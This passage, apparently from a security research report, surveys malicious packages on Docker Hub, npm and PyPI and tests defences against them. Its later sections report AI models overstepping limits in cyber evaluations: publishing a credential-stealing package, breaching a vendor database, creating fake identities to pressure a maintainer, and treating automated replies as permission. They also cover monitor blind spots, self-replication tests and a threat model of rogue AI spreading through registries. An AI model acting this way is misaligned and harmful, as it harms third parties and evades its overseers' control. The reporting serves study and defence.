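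Measured by machines rather than pulls, docker123321 had a moderate reach, although its images stayed available for a long time. The coins its wallet received correspond to roughly 400 to 6,000 machines mining at a time. If LiteLLM's downloads came at a steady rate, there were more than 6,000 downloads in the first eight minutes. As with pulls, one build server may account for many of them.

The security scanner Trivy is a closer parallel to the hijacked packages. In March 2026, attackers replaced its Docker Hub images, which had many regular users. The replacements stayed available for about three and a half days, longer than the hijacked releases in the table but not nearly as long as the mining images from unknown accounts.

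## Tests of malware detectors and release signing

Registries removed most of the hijacked releases within hours, but many machines had installed them by then. A scanner that checks every upload could shorten that delay, and a package manager can refuse a release that is very new or lacks the usual signatures. Researchers have tested each of these defences on real malicious packages.

### Eleven detectors on one set of npm packages

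Developers of malware detectors usually test them on their own collections, which makes the results hard to compare. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares 11 tools on the same npm packages. The set contained 6,420 malicious versions, many of them recovered from mirrors, and 7,288 popular packages with no known malware.

Three experts reviewed 7,787 package versions that academic datasets or public warnings listed as malicious. They rejected 1,367 (18%) because fewer than two of the three recognized a malicious action. Counts of malicious packages may therefore be too high if nobody has checked the packages in this way.

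The table shows eight of the configurations tested. The false-alarm rates follow from the precision and recall in the paper.

| Tool | Approach | Malicious versions found | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Packj, code only | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 86% |
| Packj, with a test run | Also runs the package and records its behavior | 95.5% | 64% |
| IntelGuard | Language model that compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
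| OSSGadget | Searches for suspicious text patterns | 91.6% | 79% |
| GuardDog | Rules that trace where data goes | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SAP, decision tree | Machine learning on file statistics | 65.6% | 0.07% |
| GENIE | Rules that require strong evidence of theft | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| SocketAI | Language model that judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |

The tools disagree mainly because malicious and harmless packages use the same functions. A build tool starts other programs and downloads files, and so does a dropper. Packj flags nearly every package that could do harm, while GENIE waits for strong evidence of harm and misses more than half of the malware. IntelGuard and SocketAI even used the same language model. IntelGuard found about twice as much malware because it first gave the model similar known cases to compare. (The researchers rebuilt SocketAI from its published description, so the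 commercial version may do better.)

Running two tools together can catch more malware, but some pairs also produce many more false alarms. Adding Packj to GuardDog caught another 665 malicious versions but raised 6,015 more false alarms. The best pair, IntelGuard and a machine-learning tool called MalPacDetector, found 97.2% of the malware with few extra false alarms.

Some tools also became less useful over time. SAP's decision tree found 87% of the malicious versions from 2021 but only 39% of those from 2023, because the malware had become simpler and looked more like ordinary code. About 80% of the malicious versions did not hide what they did. Guo and colleagues attribute this to npm not scanning packages before publication. That may have changed, since Antipov (2026) reported in August in *Ваш код подозрителен по умолчанию* that npm had begun to inspect packages more strictly.

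### The base-rate problem in a 37-day trial

Almost half of the packages in that comparison were malicious. On a real registry, nearly all uploads are harmless, so even a low false-alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct ones.

*One Detector Fits All* (Montaruli, Compagna and colleagues, 2025) tested a machine-learning detector on 91,949 releases uploaded to PyPI from March 31 to May 6, 2025. Only 216 were known to be malicious, or about one in 426. If GuardDog had performed on these releases as it did on the npm set, it would have flagged about 194 malicious releases and 2,250 harmless ones. Only 8% of its alerts would have been correct, compared with 97% on the npm set. The true figure would differ, partly because popular packages trigger more false alarms than most.

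Montaruli and colleagues could set their detector to be more or less cautious:

| Highest false-alarm rate allowed | Malicious releases found | False alarms | Alerts per week | Correct alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 77 | 35 | 21 | 69% |
| 0.1% | 92 | 81 | 33 | 53% |
| 1% | 180 | 781 | 182 | 19% |
| 10% | 196 | 9,152 | About 1,770 | 2% |

At 0.1%, the setting chosen for the trial, the detector found 2.48 malicious releases a day and raised about two false alarms, but it missed 124 of the 216 malicious releases.

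The paper assumes that reviewers have about 20 minutes a week for this work and need about one minute per alert, based on earlier interviews with PyPI's maintainers. Montaruli and colleagues calculate that the false alarms at 0.1% would take 15 minutes a week, which is within that limit. But reviewers can't tell which alerts are false until they have looked at them, and checking all 33 would take 33 minutes.

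At 1%, checking every alert would take about three hours a week, nine times the available time, and about two and a half of those hours would be spent on false alarms. The detector would find 88 more malicious releases over the 37 days, but it would also raise roughly eight more false alarms for each of them.

The 20-minute figure may be out of date. PyPI received more than 2,000 malware reports in 2025, or about 40 a week, so its administrators already handle about as many reports as the detector would produce at the 0.1% setting. The 1% setting would add almost five times that number. PyPI introduced a malware scanner in 2020 and dropped it two years later because it produced too many false alarms.

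The detection rates are probably too high. Montaruli and colleagues counted a release as malicious if it was in a public database or they confirmed one of the detector's alerts by hand. A malicious release that everyone missed therefore counted as harmless. Results from prepared test sets are even less reliable. With false alarms limited to 1%, an earlier version of the detector found 96% of the malware in a standard collection but only 69% in an 80-day trial on PyPI. At the same limit, GuardDog found less than 7% of the malware in that collection, although it had found 90% on npm. GuardDog uses different rules for Python, and its false-alarm rate on npm was above 1%.

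A company has an easier task because it needs to check only the packages it uses. Montaruli and colleagues tested this with a large software company that used 584 Python packages, which had 1,596 releases during the 37 days. Even the 10% setting produced only 46 false alarms. None of the packages was attacked, so the test showed that the workload was manageable but couldn't show whether the detector would catch an attack.

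We learn little about miners from either study. Guo and colleagues sorted their malware into 11 types of behavior, none of which was mining. Most of their malicious packages collected data and sent it out. Montaruli and colleagues described none of the campaigns they found on PyPI as mining. Most of those campaigns stole data, and a few consisted of droppers, which could install a miner.

### What provenance proves

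Provenance concerns where a release came from, so checking it doesn't require guessing what the code will do. npm and PyPI also support trusted publishing, which lets a maintainer register a build job that can then publish releases without a stored password or key.

A valid provenance record proves that a release came from the build job and source repository it names, but not that the source code is harmless or that the maintainer approved it. For example, the first two malicious ultralytics releases came from the project's own build job.

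In September 2026, an attacker published malware with valid provenance in the npm package @dforge-core/dforge-mcp. *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the attacker controlled the maintainer's account for 105 minutes on September 9 and could change the project's source code and release job. The first malicious release failed to install. The second contained a program that gave the attacker remote control of the machine it ran on, and it was the package's latest version for about 36 minutes.

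That release passed through GitHub Actions and trusted publishing like any other, and its signed record correctly identifies the attacker's change to the source code. CloudSEK, the security company that investigated, wrote that provenance "attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest." The company found no evidence that the attacker had compromised any organization.

Provenance also helps only if someone checks that it names the right repository. Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) describes a flaw in how npm identified repositories. If a maintainer had renamed or deleted a repository, someone else could register its old name and publish the package, with valid provenance naming the new owner's repository. GitHub, which owns npm, has since released fixes, but nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

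### Twelve hijacks reconstructed

A change in how a project publishes its releases might reveal an attack. *A Difference Without a Distinction* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) tested this idea on 12 incidents from 2018 to 2026 in which attackers had used stolen accounts or publishing keys. The incidents include the hijacks of ua-parser-js, ultralytics, LiteLLM and axios, and involve 41 malicious releases of 15 packages. The 41 do not include the ultralytics releases that came from the project's own build job.

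The registries had deleted these releases, so Santos-Grueiro reconstructed their records from warnings and incident reports, then checked which signals would have flagged them:

| Signal | Malicious releases flagged |
|---|---|
| Weaker evidence of origin than an earlier release had | 17 of 41 |
| Weaker evidence of origin than the release just before | 5 of 41 |
| A different signer in the provenance record | 0 of 41 |
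| A different signing key | 1 of 41 |
| An account that had never published the package | 0 of the 21 with a known account |

The first signal is an optional rule in the package manager pnpm. It ranks releases from a trusted publisher highest, then those with only provenance, then those with neither, and it refuses any release that ranks below an earlier one. The rule flagged malicious releases in five of the 12 incidents, all involving packages that had already published with provenance. The other packages had no earlier evidence to compare against. The signer check found nothing because none of the malicious releases had a signed provenance record, and the account check found nothing because the attackers used the maintainers' own accounts. The one different key was unrelated to the attack, because npm had changed its own signing key.

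Santos-Grueiro calculates that attackers with the same access could have added enough evidence to get 15 of the 17 past the rule, so even that count may be too high. Among 1,654 npm packages attacked since April 2023, only 17.5% had earlier evidence for the rule to use. Because a few large campaigns account for many of those packages, the uncertainty range is wide, from 6.5% to 43.9%. Attackers also published 119 malicious versions through projects' own trusted publishers, as in the September case, and the rule flags none of them.

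The rule also blocks genuine releases. With it switched on, the latest versions of 16 of the 1,000 most popular npm packages would not install. One release, semver 6.3.1, caused 14 of these failures. It fixes a security problem in an older version of a very widely used package, and a maintainer had published it by hand without provenance. Missing provenance also doesn't distinguish the attackers' axios 0.30.4 from the maintainers' 0.30.3. Both came from the same account without provenance, and their records differed only in an e-mail address that the attackers had changed.

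A project can set npm to refuse uploads made with a publishing key. That would have stopped the 20 malicious releases that attackers published using only a stolen key, but none of the 21 they published from accounts they had taken over. Since May 2026, npm has also let projects hold each release until a maintainer approves it with a second login step, according to GitHub. Publishing keys that skip this step still work, but GitHub's *Restricting npm bypass-2FA granular access tokens* (2026) gives January 2027 as the target for ending direct publishing with them.

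### Waiting periods and install scripts

The age of a release was a better guide to its safety than its signatures were. The 41 malicious releases stayed online for a median of 3.1 hours, and none with a known removal time lasted more than 2.5 days. A strict one-day wait before installing new versions would have kept out 36 of them, and a seven-day wait would have kept out 40. The removal time of the remaining release is unknown.

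pnpm's rule flags all five releases that a one-day wait would not have stopped, so the two measures together would have kept out all 41. But those five come from the two incidents in which Santos-Grueiro partly inferred that provenance was missing, so this result is less certain than it looks.

Well-known hijacks may also be removed faster than others. Of 4,229 malicious versions of established npm packages, 76% had a public warning within a day and 83% within a week. Warnings often come after removal, so waiting a day or a week before installing a new version would probably have stopped more than these shares. Lookalike packages can stay up longer, as sympy-dev did.

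A waiting period also works only if someone finds the malware before it ends. At ultralytics, the first signs came from users who had installed the new release. If everyone waited, more of the detection would fall to automatic scanners, such as the one that caught klow after four downloads. Speakers at an October 2026 conference of OpenSSF (2026), an industry group for open-source security, wrote that nobody had yet used evidence to decide how long the wait should be.

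Most people have to turn the waiting period on themselves:

- **npm** has a setting for it, but JFrog's *ARTIFACTORY* lists it as off by default.
- **pnpm** waits one day by default since version 11, but installs a newer release anyway if no older one fits. Users who set the period themselves get a strict wait.
- **pip** has offered an option since version 26.0, released in January 2026. As *Package managers need to cool down* (2026) explains, users first had to give a fixed date, and version 26.1 added periods such as a number of days.

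Install scripts are a more specific target for defenders. Guo and colleagues found that 72% of their malicious versions abused them, and that 21% had malicious code only there. They cite an earlier estimate that only 2.2% of all npm packages have such scripts. Blocking them by default, as npm 12 does, therefore removes a common method of attack while affecting few genuine packages. Unless the user allows them, npm 12 also refuses dependencies from outside the registry, such as those fetched directly from a web address. GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) lists the changes.

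Three days after npm 12 came out, an attacker published a malicious version of the package jscrambler whose install script stole credentials. SC Media's *Jscrambler npm package version 8.14.0 contained a malicious infostealer* (2026) states that the attack bypassed npm's new protections. But the brief describes an ordinary install script, which npm 12 would skip unless the user had approved it, so the victims were probably using older versions of npm or other settings.

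Blocking install scripts does not stop malicious code that runs later, such as the malware in dforge-mcp, which ran when someone launched the program. PyPI still lets packages run code at install. But of the 92 malicious releases that Montaruli and colleagues' detector found at the 0.1% setting, only 35 had their malicious code in the setup file, which can run during installation.

Large companies can now apply several of these checks at once. Help Net Security's *GitHub’s npm package firewall can block brand-new versions before they install* (2026) describes a GitHub firewall that examines npm packages before they reach a company's machines. It can block newly published versions and, according to TecnoAndroid's *GitHub Package Firewall*, releases that lack the provenance earlier ones had. Its check for known malware is on by default but relies on GitHub's list of warnings, which still had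 no entry for the malicious dforge-mcp release eleven days after it came out.

### Checks on Docker Hub's community images

Docker Hub has no comparable barrier for community images. It normally publishes them without a review or waiting period and doesn't require provenance. Docker may scan these images without announcing it, but the older group of mining images that Flare found apparently stayed online for years.

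Docker leaves most of the checking to users, which doesn't help when an intruder chooses the image. If Docker Hub scanned images itself, it could also stop intruders from pulling them, unless they switched to another registry. It would face the same base-rate problem as PyPI, with the added difficulty that some people pull images containing XMRig to mine on their own machines.

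## AI systems that published, arrived in or installed packages

As far as anyone knows, people were behind all the miners and hijacked releases described so far. In 2026, an AI model uploaded malware to PyPI by itself, and a hijacked npm package installed an AI agent on its users' machines. A researcher also measured how often coding models recommend packages that don't exist. No AI copied itself through a registry in any of these cases.

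### Claude Mythos 5's package on PyPI

On July 30, 2026, the AI company Anthropic disclosed that its model Claude Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI during a test of its hacking skills. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and find a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the model in the prompt that it had no internet access, but set no limits on where it could look. But the test machines could reach the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its testing partner, Irregular. The model also ran without the classifiers that block hacking in the public versions, because Anthropic wanted to measure its full ability.

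In the test files, the model found setup instructions telling the fictional company's employees to install a Python package that did not exist on PyPI. Anyone who registered that name could get code onto the employees' machines. Anthropic isn't sure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution. The model set out to register the name and upload code that would collect login details from any machine that installed it.

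Getting a PyPI account took most of the run. The model needed an email address to sign up, and a phone number to get the email address. It looked for a free phone number, then for money to pay for one, and found neither. It finally signed up with a free email provider that PyPI had not blocked. Anthropic numbers the model's actions in a longer assessment, which the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1628* (2026) dates to September 9. The model had settled on its plan by action 69 of 1,881 and began publishing about 1,300 actions later, around action 1,395.

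The model published three versions of one package and was preparing a second when the session timed out. The first package was online for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. In July, Anthropic had identified only one of the 15 as a security company's scanner. By September, it believed that all 15 belonged to security vendors that install new packages in isolated environments to check them. There is no sign that any developer installed the package, and few would have had a reason to install it, because its name came from a fictional company's instructions.

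The isolation failed at one vendor, whose scanner exposed login details while running the package. The model used them to get into the vendor's live database. The vendor had installed the package to check it for malware, and was the only company whose data the model reached through the package.

Anthropic writes that PyPI's own security systems removed the package automatically, but doesn't say what triggered them. Trusted reporters may have flagged it, as they did telnyx, and they may include the owners of some of the 15 scanners. The package was removed within about an hour, even though it had no ordinary users to complain, while the lookalike package sympy-dev had stayed up for six or seven days.

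Nobody seems to have noticed that the publisher was an AI. Anthropic found out on July 24, when it searched its test records after a similar disclosure by OpenAI. Anthropic has not published the upload date, but the earliest of the incidents it disclosed in July took place in April.

#### What the model took its situation to be

In July, Anthropic wrote that the model had believed it was in a simulation. The evidence was the reasoning the model wrote before each action. Early in the run, the model described an upload to the real PyPI as a real attack and "NOT okay", then concluded that the internet was probably simulated. Later, when security scanners installed the package, it described them as scripted parts of the exercise.

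Anthropic has since said that it should not have made such a strong claim about the model's beliefs. Its researchers showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each piece of evidence from the run without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly described evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. Anthropic calls this biased reasoning, because the model interpreted the evidence in the way that let it continue the task.

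The researchers also restarted the run from several points, each time with a small change:

| Change | What the model did |
|---|---|
| Added signs that the internet was real, just before it committed to the plan | Wrote that the target might be real in 88% of trials instead of 11%, but went ahead about as often as before (roughly 45%) |
| Stated outright that the server was on the public internet | Never uploaded the package by the original route, but looked for a simulated way to do it in 22% of trials |
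| Reminded it to stay within the task's scope, immediately before the next action | Stopped in 90% of trials |
| Gave the same reminder three turns earlier | Stopped in 40% of trials |

Without a reminder, the model never stopped in these trials. It could recognize a real target, and a blunt statement or a new instruction usually deterred it, but weaker evidence affected its writing much more than its actions. Anthropic also used tools designed to interpret a model's internal activity and found weak hints of doubts that the model had not written down, but it considers these results inconclusive.

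Mythos 5 was not a rogue AI in the sense used here. It pursued the task it had been given, on machines whose operators could have stopped it, although nobody was watching closely enough to do so. Anthropic found no attempt by the model to copy itself, hide its actions or work with other agents. The package collected login details but is not reported to have stayed on any of the 15 systems. However, the model devised and published the package, and through it got into a company's database, without a person's help.

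Anthropic tested its safeguards against the run and found that the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, one of its public models, would have blocked it. A newer monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed it, because the model's reasoning would have led the monitor to conclude, as the model had, that nothing was real. This is a serious weakness in a method that depends on what a model writes about its own actions.

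In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs. The later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, still did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about applying these rates to the real world because the later models took such actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated.

Such incidents appear to be rare in Anthropic's records. A search of about 481 million transcripts found four of this severity, and the PyPI upload is the only one that Anthropic describes as involving a registry. The search could have missed others, since an earlier, narrower search missed one of the four.

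### Fake identities and a real maintainer

A malicious change to a project's source code can reach users through the project's next release, so an attacker doesn't need to publish a new package. An agent running Mythos 5 tried this in July 2026, according to *Incident Report: unsanctioned agent behaviour during cyber testing* (2026) by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models.

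AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times on two simulated computer networks that they had to break into. It gave the agents open internet access so that they could download tools, and it switched off the developers' hacking classifiers. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the networks that the agents were allowed to attack and several systems that they were not. But AISI did not specifically tell them to keep their attacks off the internet or to avoid deceiving people. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt also made it look as if the task had no permitted solution. This mistake can't fully explain the agents' misbehavior, because they also misbehaved in some runs where they had everything they needed.

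AISI counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Two came from a single run of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other 17 came from nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs. Most of the actions were part of one sustained effort by one agent, so they were not 19 separate attacks.

That agent proposed a change containing malicious code to a public project on GitHub. It had researched the project's maintainers, and it created several fake identities to press one of them to approve the change. SC Media identifies the project as myNetwork and reports that Sinan Can Demir warned the maintainer that the code would install malware. The agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and used another fake account to discredit Demir. The maintainer rejected the change.

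AISI discovered the behavior on July 28, three days after it began, when its security staff noticed data leaving through the Tor network. They stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, but noted that in several cases the outcome had depended on people being alert, with no technical barrier as a backup. It could not establish when, or how far, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people.

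Another agent left public messages on GitHub offering to cooperate with other agents on the same task. The messages included instructions for reusing its accounts and files, which later agents found and used. This reuse may matter more for a rogue AI than the failed attack. Mythos 5 had needed about 1,300 actions to publish from its own PyPI account, and an agent that takes over an existing account can skip most of that work. The accounts and instructions remained available after the agent's run ended, though the agent itself did not continue. AISI found no attempt to break out of the agents' isolated machines.

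### Simulated attacks by GPT-6 Astra

In September 2026, AISI reported that, in simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra attacked open-source projects outside the scope of its task more often than earlier OpenAI models did. The attacks resembled the one on myNetwork. AISI tested Astra before its public release, with the hacking classifiers off and no connection to live systems. Astra completed an attack in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3% and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026).

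In a run described in Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain*, the testers gave Astra a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task. Astra proposed the attack, picked a piece of outside software and wrote malicious code for it. To win the simulated reviewer's trust, it first sent harmless contributions and posted supportive comments from fake accounts. The reviewer eventually approved the malicious code.

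The 29.2% therefore doesn't estimate how often Astra would do this in normal use. The runs began after the permitted approach had failed, which gave the model more reason to try other approaches. The rate of completed attacks also depends on how easily the simulated reviewer gave in, and the real maintainer of myNetwork did not give in. The comparison between models is more informative if they faced the same conditions, but it covers only three models from one company.

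AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally completed an attack on the simulated internet, so vague instructions probably don't explain all of this behavior.

Astra often asked for permission first, which neither of the older models did. It got an automated reply telling it to use its best judgment, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is a useful safeguard only if a person answers. The security company Socket reports in *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* that OpenAI's technical documentation for Astra also describes simulated attacks of this kind by outside evaluators, but that OpenAI left them out of its launch announcement.

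According to AISI, the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently because of them. AISI concluded that Astra might attempt the same behavior outside a simulation. The July runs give some support to this conclusion, because Mythos 5 did similar things to real people, but Mythos 5 is a different model from a different company.

### OpenClaw in a hijacked Cline release

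On February 17, 2026, an attacker published a hijacked release of Cline, an AI coding assistant, on npm. Without asking for consent, the release also installed OpenClaw, an AI agent that can run commands and handle files on its user's machine. The release was online for about eight hours and had about 4,000 downloads.

Nobody has published a count of the agents that ran, and the 4,000 downloads are closer to an upper limit. OpenClaw may have sat unused on many machines, because after installing it someone normally has to connect it to a language model and start it.

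OpenClaw's files would probably have stayed, though, even after a user replaced the hijacked Cline with a clean version. The hijacked release installed OpenClaw as a separate program, and npm does not remove one program when the user updates another. The user would have had to uninstall OpenClaw separately, and it is not known how many people did.

Like the miner XMRig, OpenClaw is legitimate software that many people install on purpose. An AI agent could therefore remain on a machine after a hijack without any malware for a scanner to find.

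The case shows that a package can deliver an AI agent in the same way as a miner. It is little evidence about rogue AI, because the agent did not arrange its own installation. OpenClaw also typically relies on a language model running on another company's servers. In that setup, copying OpenClaw does not copy the model, and the copy stops working if the company cuts off access. The hijacked release used an install script, which npm 12 would block by default.

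### Package names that coding models invent

Mythos 5's plan on PyPI relied on an unregistered package name that appeared in someone's instructions. Coding models regularly produce such names. If a model's answer includes a package that doesn't exist, an attacker can register the name and wait for someone to install it. Security researchers call this slopsquatting.

Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, gave five models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek about 40,000 programming questions each and collected 199,840 answers. Depending on the model, 3.6% to 5.0% of the packages mentioned did not exist, and 2.2% to 3.4% of the answers contained at least one invented name. All five models made more of these mistakes in Python than in JavaScript.

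An earlier study by Spracklen and colleagues, whose questions Churilov reused, found average rates of 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones. The best model in that study already had a rate of 3.6%, so commercial models have improved little. The evidence that open models have caught up comes from only one model, DeepSeek V3.2.

Invented package names are easy to overcount. Some Python packages have one name on PyPI and another in code, so correct code can seem to refer to a package that doesn't exist. Earlier versions of Churilov's paper counted such packages as invented and also checked names against outdated lists. Correcting these and smaller errors lowered every model's rate of invented names by about a fifth.

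The models invented 2,282 different names, and 25 of them (about 1%) had an owner within roughly six months:

- 22 were packages with files in them, which Churilov did not inspect.
- One had carried malware, which npm removed.
- One was an empty package whose publisher described it as a name reservation.
- One was an empty package under a name that Churilov's own paper had printed.

At least one attacker used an invented name, but most of the other registrations could be innocent. Developers may have wanted the same names for genuine packages, and researchers sometimes register names to keep attackers from using them.

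A list of the invented names that all the models had in common became public by accident, which let Churilov also test whether publishing such names attracts attackers. About 1% of the published names gained an owner, the same share as for the unpublished ones. The groups were so small that the study could reliably have detected only a large effect, such as a rise from 1% to about 10%.

The models also recommended at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past. Churilov sees these as natural targets for a new attack, but npm has blocked 13 of them with placeholders, so outsiders can't register those. The other ten were on PyPI, which also keeps a list of prohibited names, but it is not known whether the list includes them.

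None of these figures measures installations, because Churilov collected the models' answers and did not study what developers did with them. The models also answered without tools, so the study does not cover agents that can check the registry or install packages themselves. An agent that checks the registry first could avoid invented names, while one that runs the install command without checking would remove the developer's chance to notice the mistake.

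The 104 package names that all five models invented are the most attractive to an attacker, who could reach users of several companies' products by registering just one. More than half of them differ by a single character from the name of a real package, so they overlap with the lookalike names that attackers have used for years. The 104 names came up 2,699 times in total, so each appeared about 26 times on average, or once in roughly 7,700 answers.

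## Whether a rogue AI could use registries to place itself widely and unseen

The miners' record suggests an argument about rogue AI, with four premises:

1. Registries accept code from strangers.
2. Some of this code reaches many machines.
3. The owners of those machines don't notice it for a long time.
4. Each machine is useful to the AI.

The conclusion that a rogue AI could place itself widely and unseen follows only if the same piece of software meets all four conditions. The Docker Hub miners arguably met them, on hundreds or a few thousand machines at a time. But miners, unlike most AI models, can use almost any machine.

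### What AI models have done in replication tests

Researchers have mostly tested replication by giving a model access to a machine or having it break into one, not by having it publish software. Their tests still show which steps models can complete.

METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, gave an early definition of autonomous replication in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). Under this definition, an AI system can replicate autonomously to the extent that it can earn money, turn money or other resources into computing power, and install itself on new systems. It doesn't need to be able to steal its own weights, the numbers a model learns in training, because someone else may already have leaked them. METR's *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* (2024) treats agents that gather resources and evade shutdown as a distinct kind of threat.

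The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the separate skills with a set of tests called RepliBench. According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 tests. By summer 2025, two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. They were best at simplified versions of the early steps (getting money and computing power) and worst at installing themselves on new machines and staying there. AISI thought models at that point were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

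Models had already replicated themselves completely under easier conditions. In *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025) claimed the first evidence that existing models could do the whole task. One model succeeded in 70% of attempts, but the researchers had given it access to the target machine.

Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, also tested the break-in. Their agent had to find a flaw in a web application, extract login details, copy a model to the server and start it there. A run counted as a success if the copy answered requests.

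| Model | Weights it copied | Working copies | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Qwen3.5-122B | 29 of 36 runs | 81% |
| GPT-5.4 | Qwen3.5-122B | 12 of 36 | 33% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Its own | 16 of 48 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Its own | 9 of 47 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Its own | 4 of 31 | 13% |

The rates exclude runs in which the model refused, and Qwen3.5-122B refused in 77 of 124 runs. The Claude and GPT models copied Qwen's weights because they have no access to their own, so their rates measure how well they can break in and install a model, not whether they can copy themselves.

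In a separate demonstration, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a rented machine in Canada to others in the United States, Finland and India in 2 hours and 41 minutes. Each copy attacked the next machine, and nobody intervened after the first prompt.

The servers were easy targets. Each had one simple flaw and no defenses, and stored its login details where the application could reach them. The prompt also gave the model each server's address. Air and colleagues expect that the hardest part in practice would be finding servers the model can break into that also have suitable graphics cards.

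Registries might help a rogue AI reach machines with graphics cards, because people install machine-learning libraries such as ultralytics on them. But many of the first machines to run the hijacked ultralytics release were temporary build machines, so it isn't clear how much this would help.

In some runs, the agent downloaded the weights from Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, instead of copying them from the first machine, although nobody had suggested this. An AI whose weights are already public could do the same without uploading anything, but if only its developer held the weights, it would first have to get them out of the developer's systems.

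All of this concerns ability. AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts at self-replication in its tests, according to Air and colleagues.

### The size and speed of a full copy

How useful a machine is to a rogue AI depends on what the AI places on it. The AI could place a full copy of a model, a small agent that calls a model running elsewhere, or a foothold that only keeps access open for later.

A full copy of the AI needs the most from a machine. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines such a copy as a working replica with the model's weights, its application code and the software environment it runs in. The weights take up most of the space.

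Mistral Large 4, from the French company Mistral, is an example of a large model with public weights. Mistral (2026) lists 1.05 trillion parameters, the individual numbers in the weights, but the model uses only 52 billion of them, the active parameters, for each token (a short piece of text). The documentation for an earlier test version gave 49 billion, according to Exame's *Mistral lança modelo de IA focado em empresas* (2026).

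If each parameter is compressed to 4 bits, or half a byte, the weights take up about 525 GB. Morag reports that the 64 mining images in Flare's older group average about 314 MB. The model is about 1,700 times as large. It also has to fit in the machine's memory to run at a reasonable speed, and few servers have 525 GB of memory.

Speed is the next problem. For every token, the processor has to read all the active parameters from memory, so:

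tokens per second ≤ memory bandwidth ÷ data read per token

At 4 bits per parameter, a model with 52 billion active parameters requires reading 26 GB per token. Assuming a server without a graphics card can read 200 GB per second, it can produce at most 7.7 tokens per second. With 49 billion active parameters, it would read 24.5 GB per token and produce at most 8.2 tokens per second.

NVIDIA lists an 8-billion-parameter model from Mistral, Ministral 3 8B, in versions compressed to about 4 bits per parameter. By the same calculation, it needs only 4 GB, even though it uses all its parameters for every token. The table also includes Qwen3.6-35B, which has 35 billion parameters but uses only 3 billion for each token.

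| What the machine downloads | Size | Download at 1 gigabit per second | Data read per token | Most tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flare's mining image | 0.3 GB | 2.5 seconds | – | – |
| 8-billion-parameter model | 4 GB | 32 seconds | 4 GB | 50 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 17.5 GB | 2 minutes 20 seconds | 1.5 GB | 133 |
| Mistral Large 4 | 525 GB | 70 minutes | 26 GB | 8 |

These are upper limits for a model working on one request at a time. Requests processed together can share some of the memory reads, which raises the total speed. Real speeds are lower, particularly when an agent must process long web pages or program output before answering. A small rented server might have a tenth of the bandwidth, which would cut the 8-billion-parameter model to 5 tokens per second.

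Claude Mythos 5 took 1,881 actions in its run against PyPI. If each action had needed 500 tokens, a model producing 8 tokens per second would have taken about 33 hours just to generate them.

### Why idle processors suit miners better than large models

Mining consists of independent guesses, so a thousand slow machines earn as much as one machine that is a thousand times faster, and losing one doesn't stop the others. A miner therefore gains something from every idle processor, however weak.

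A machine that can't hold a large model can't run it alone. Engineers can split the model across several machines, but each token has to pass through all of them in turn over the internet, and the model stops if one of them is switched off. Unit 42 noted that most containers run without a graphics card. An estimated 400 to 6,000 machines mined for docker123321 at a time, and probably very few of them could have run a model like Mistral Large 4.

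Even a suitable server would contribute little. At 8 tokens per second, it would produce about 690,000 tokens a day. Mistral charges $2.10 per million output tokens, so the AI could buy the same output for about $1.45. That is still more than the 25 to 50 cents a miner earns per server per day, based on the earlier estimate for Morag's ten AI-themed images.

A rogue AI might value a slow copy that no provider can switch off far more than the $1.45 a day its output would be worth. But it would need only a few such copies to survive, and it could rent machines for them. An A100 graphics card, enough for the two smaller Qwen3.6 models in Air and colleagues' tests, costs $1 to $2 an hour. Renting requires money and sometimes an identity check, but it avoids the risk that a stranger finds a 525 GB program on their server.

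Small models weaken this objection. By the calculation above, Qwen3.6-35B could run quickly on an ordinary server with enough memory, and it replicated itself in 13% of runs. But those runs used a graphics card and easy targets, so they don't show that the model could do the same on the kind of machine a miner typically runs on. A rogue AI that is itself a large model could place a smaller, less capable model on thousands of machines, but that would be more like distributing a tool than copying itself.

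### What an agent or a foothold depends on

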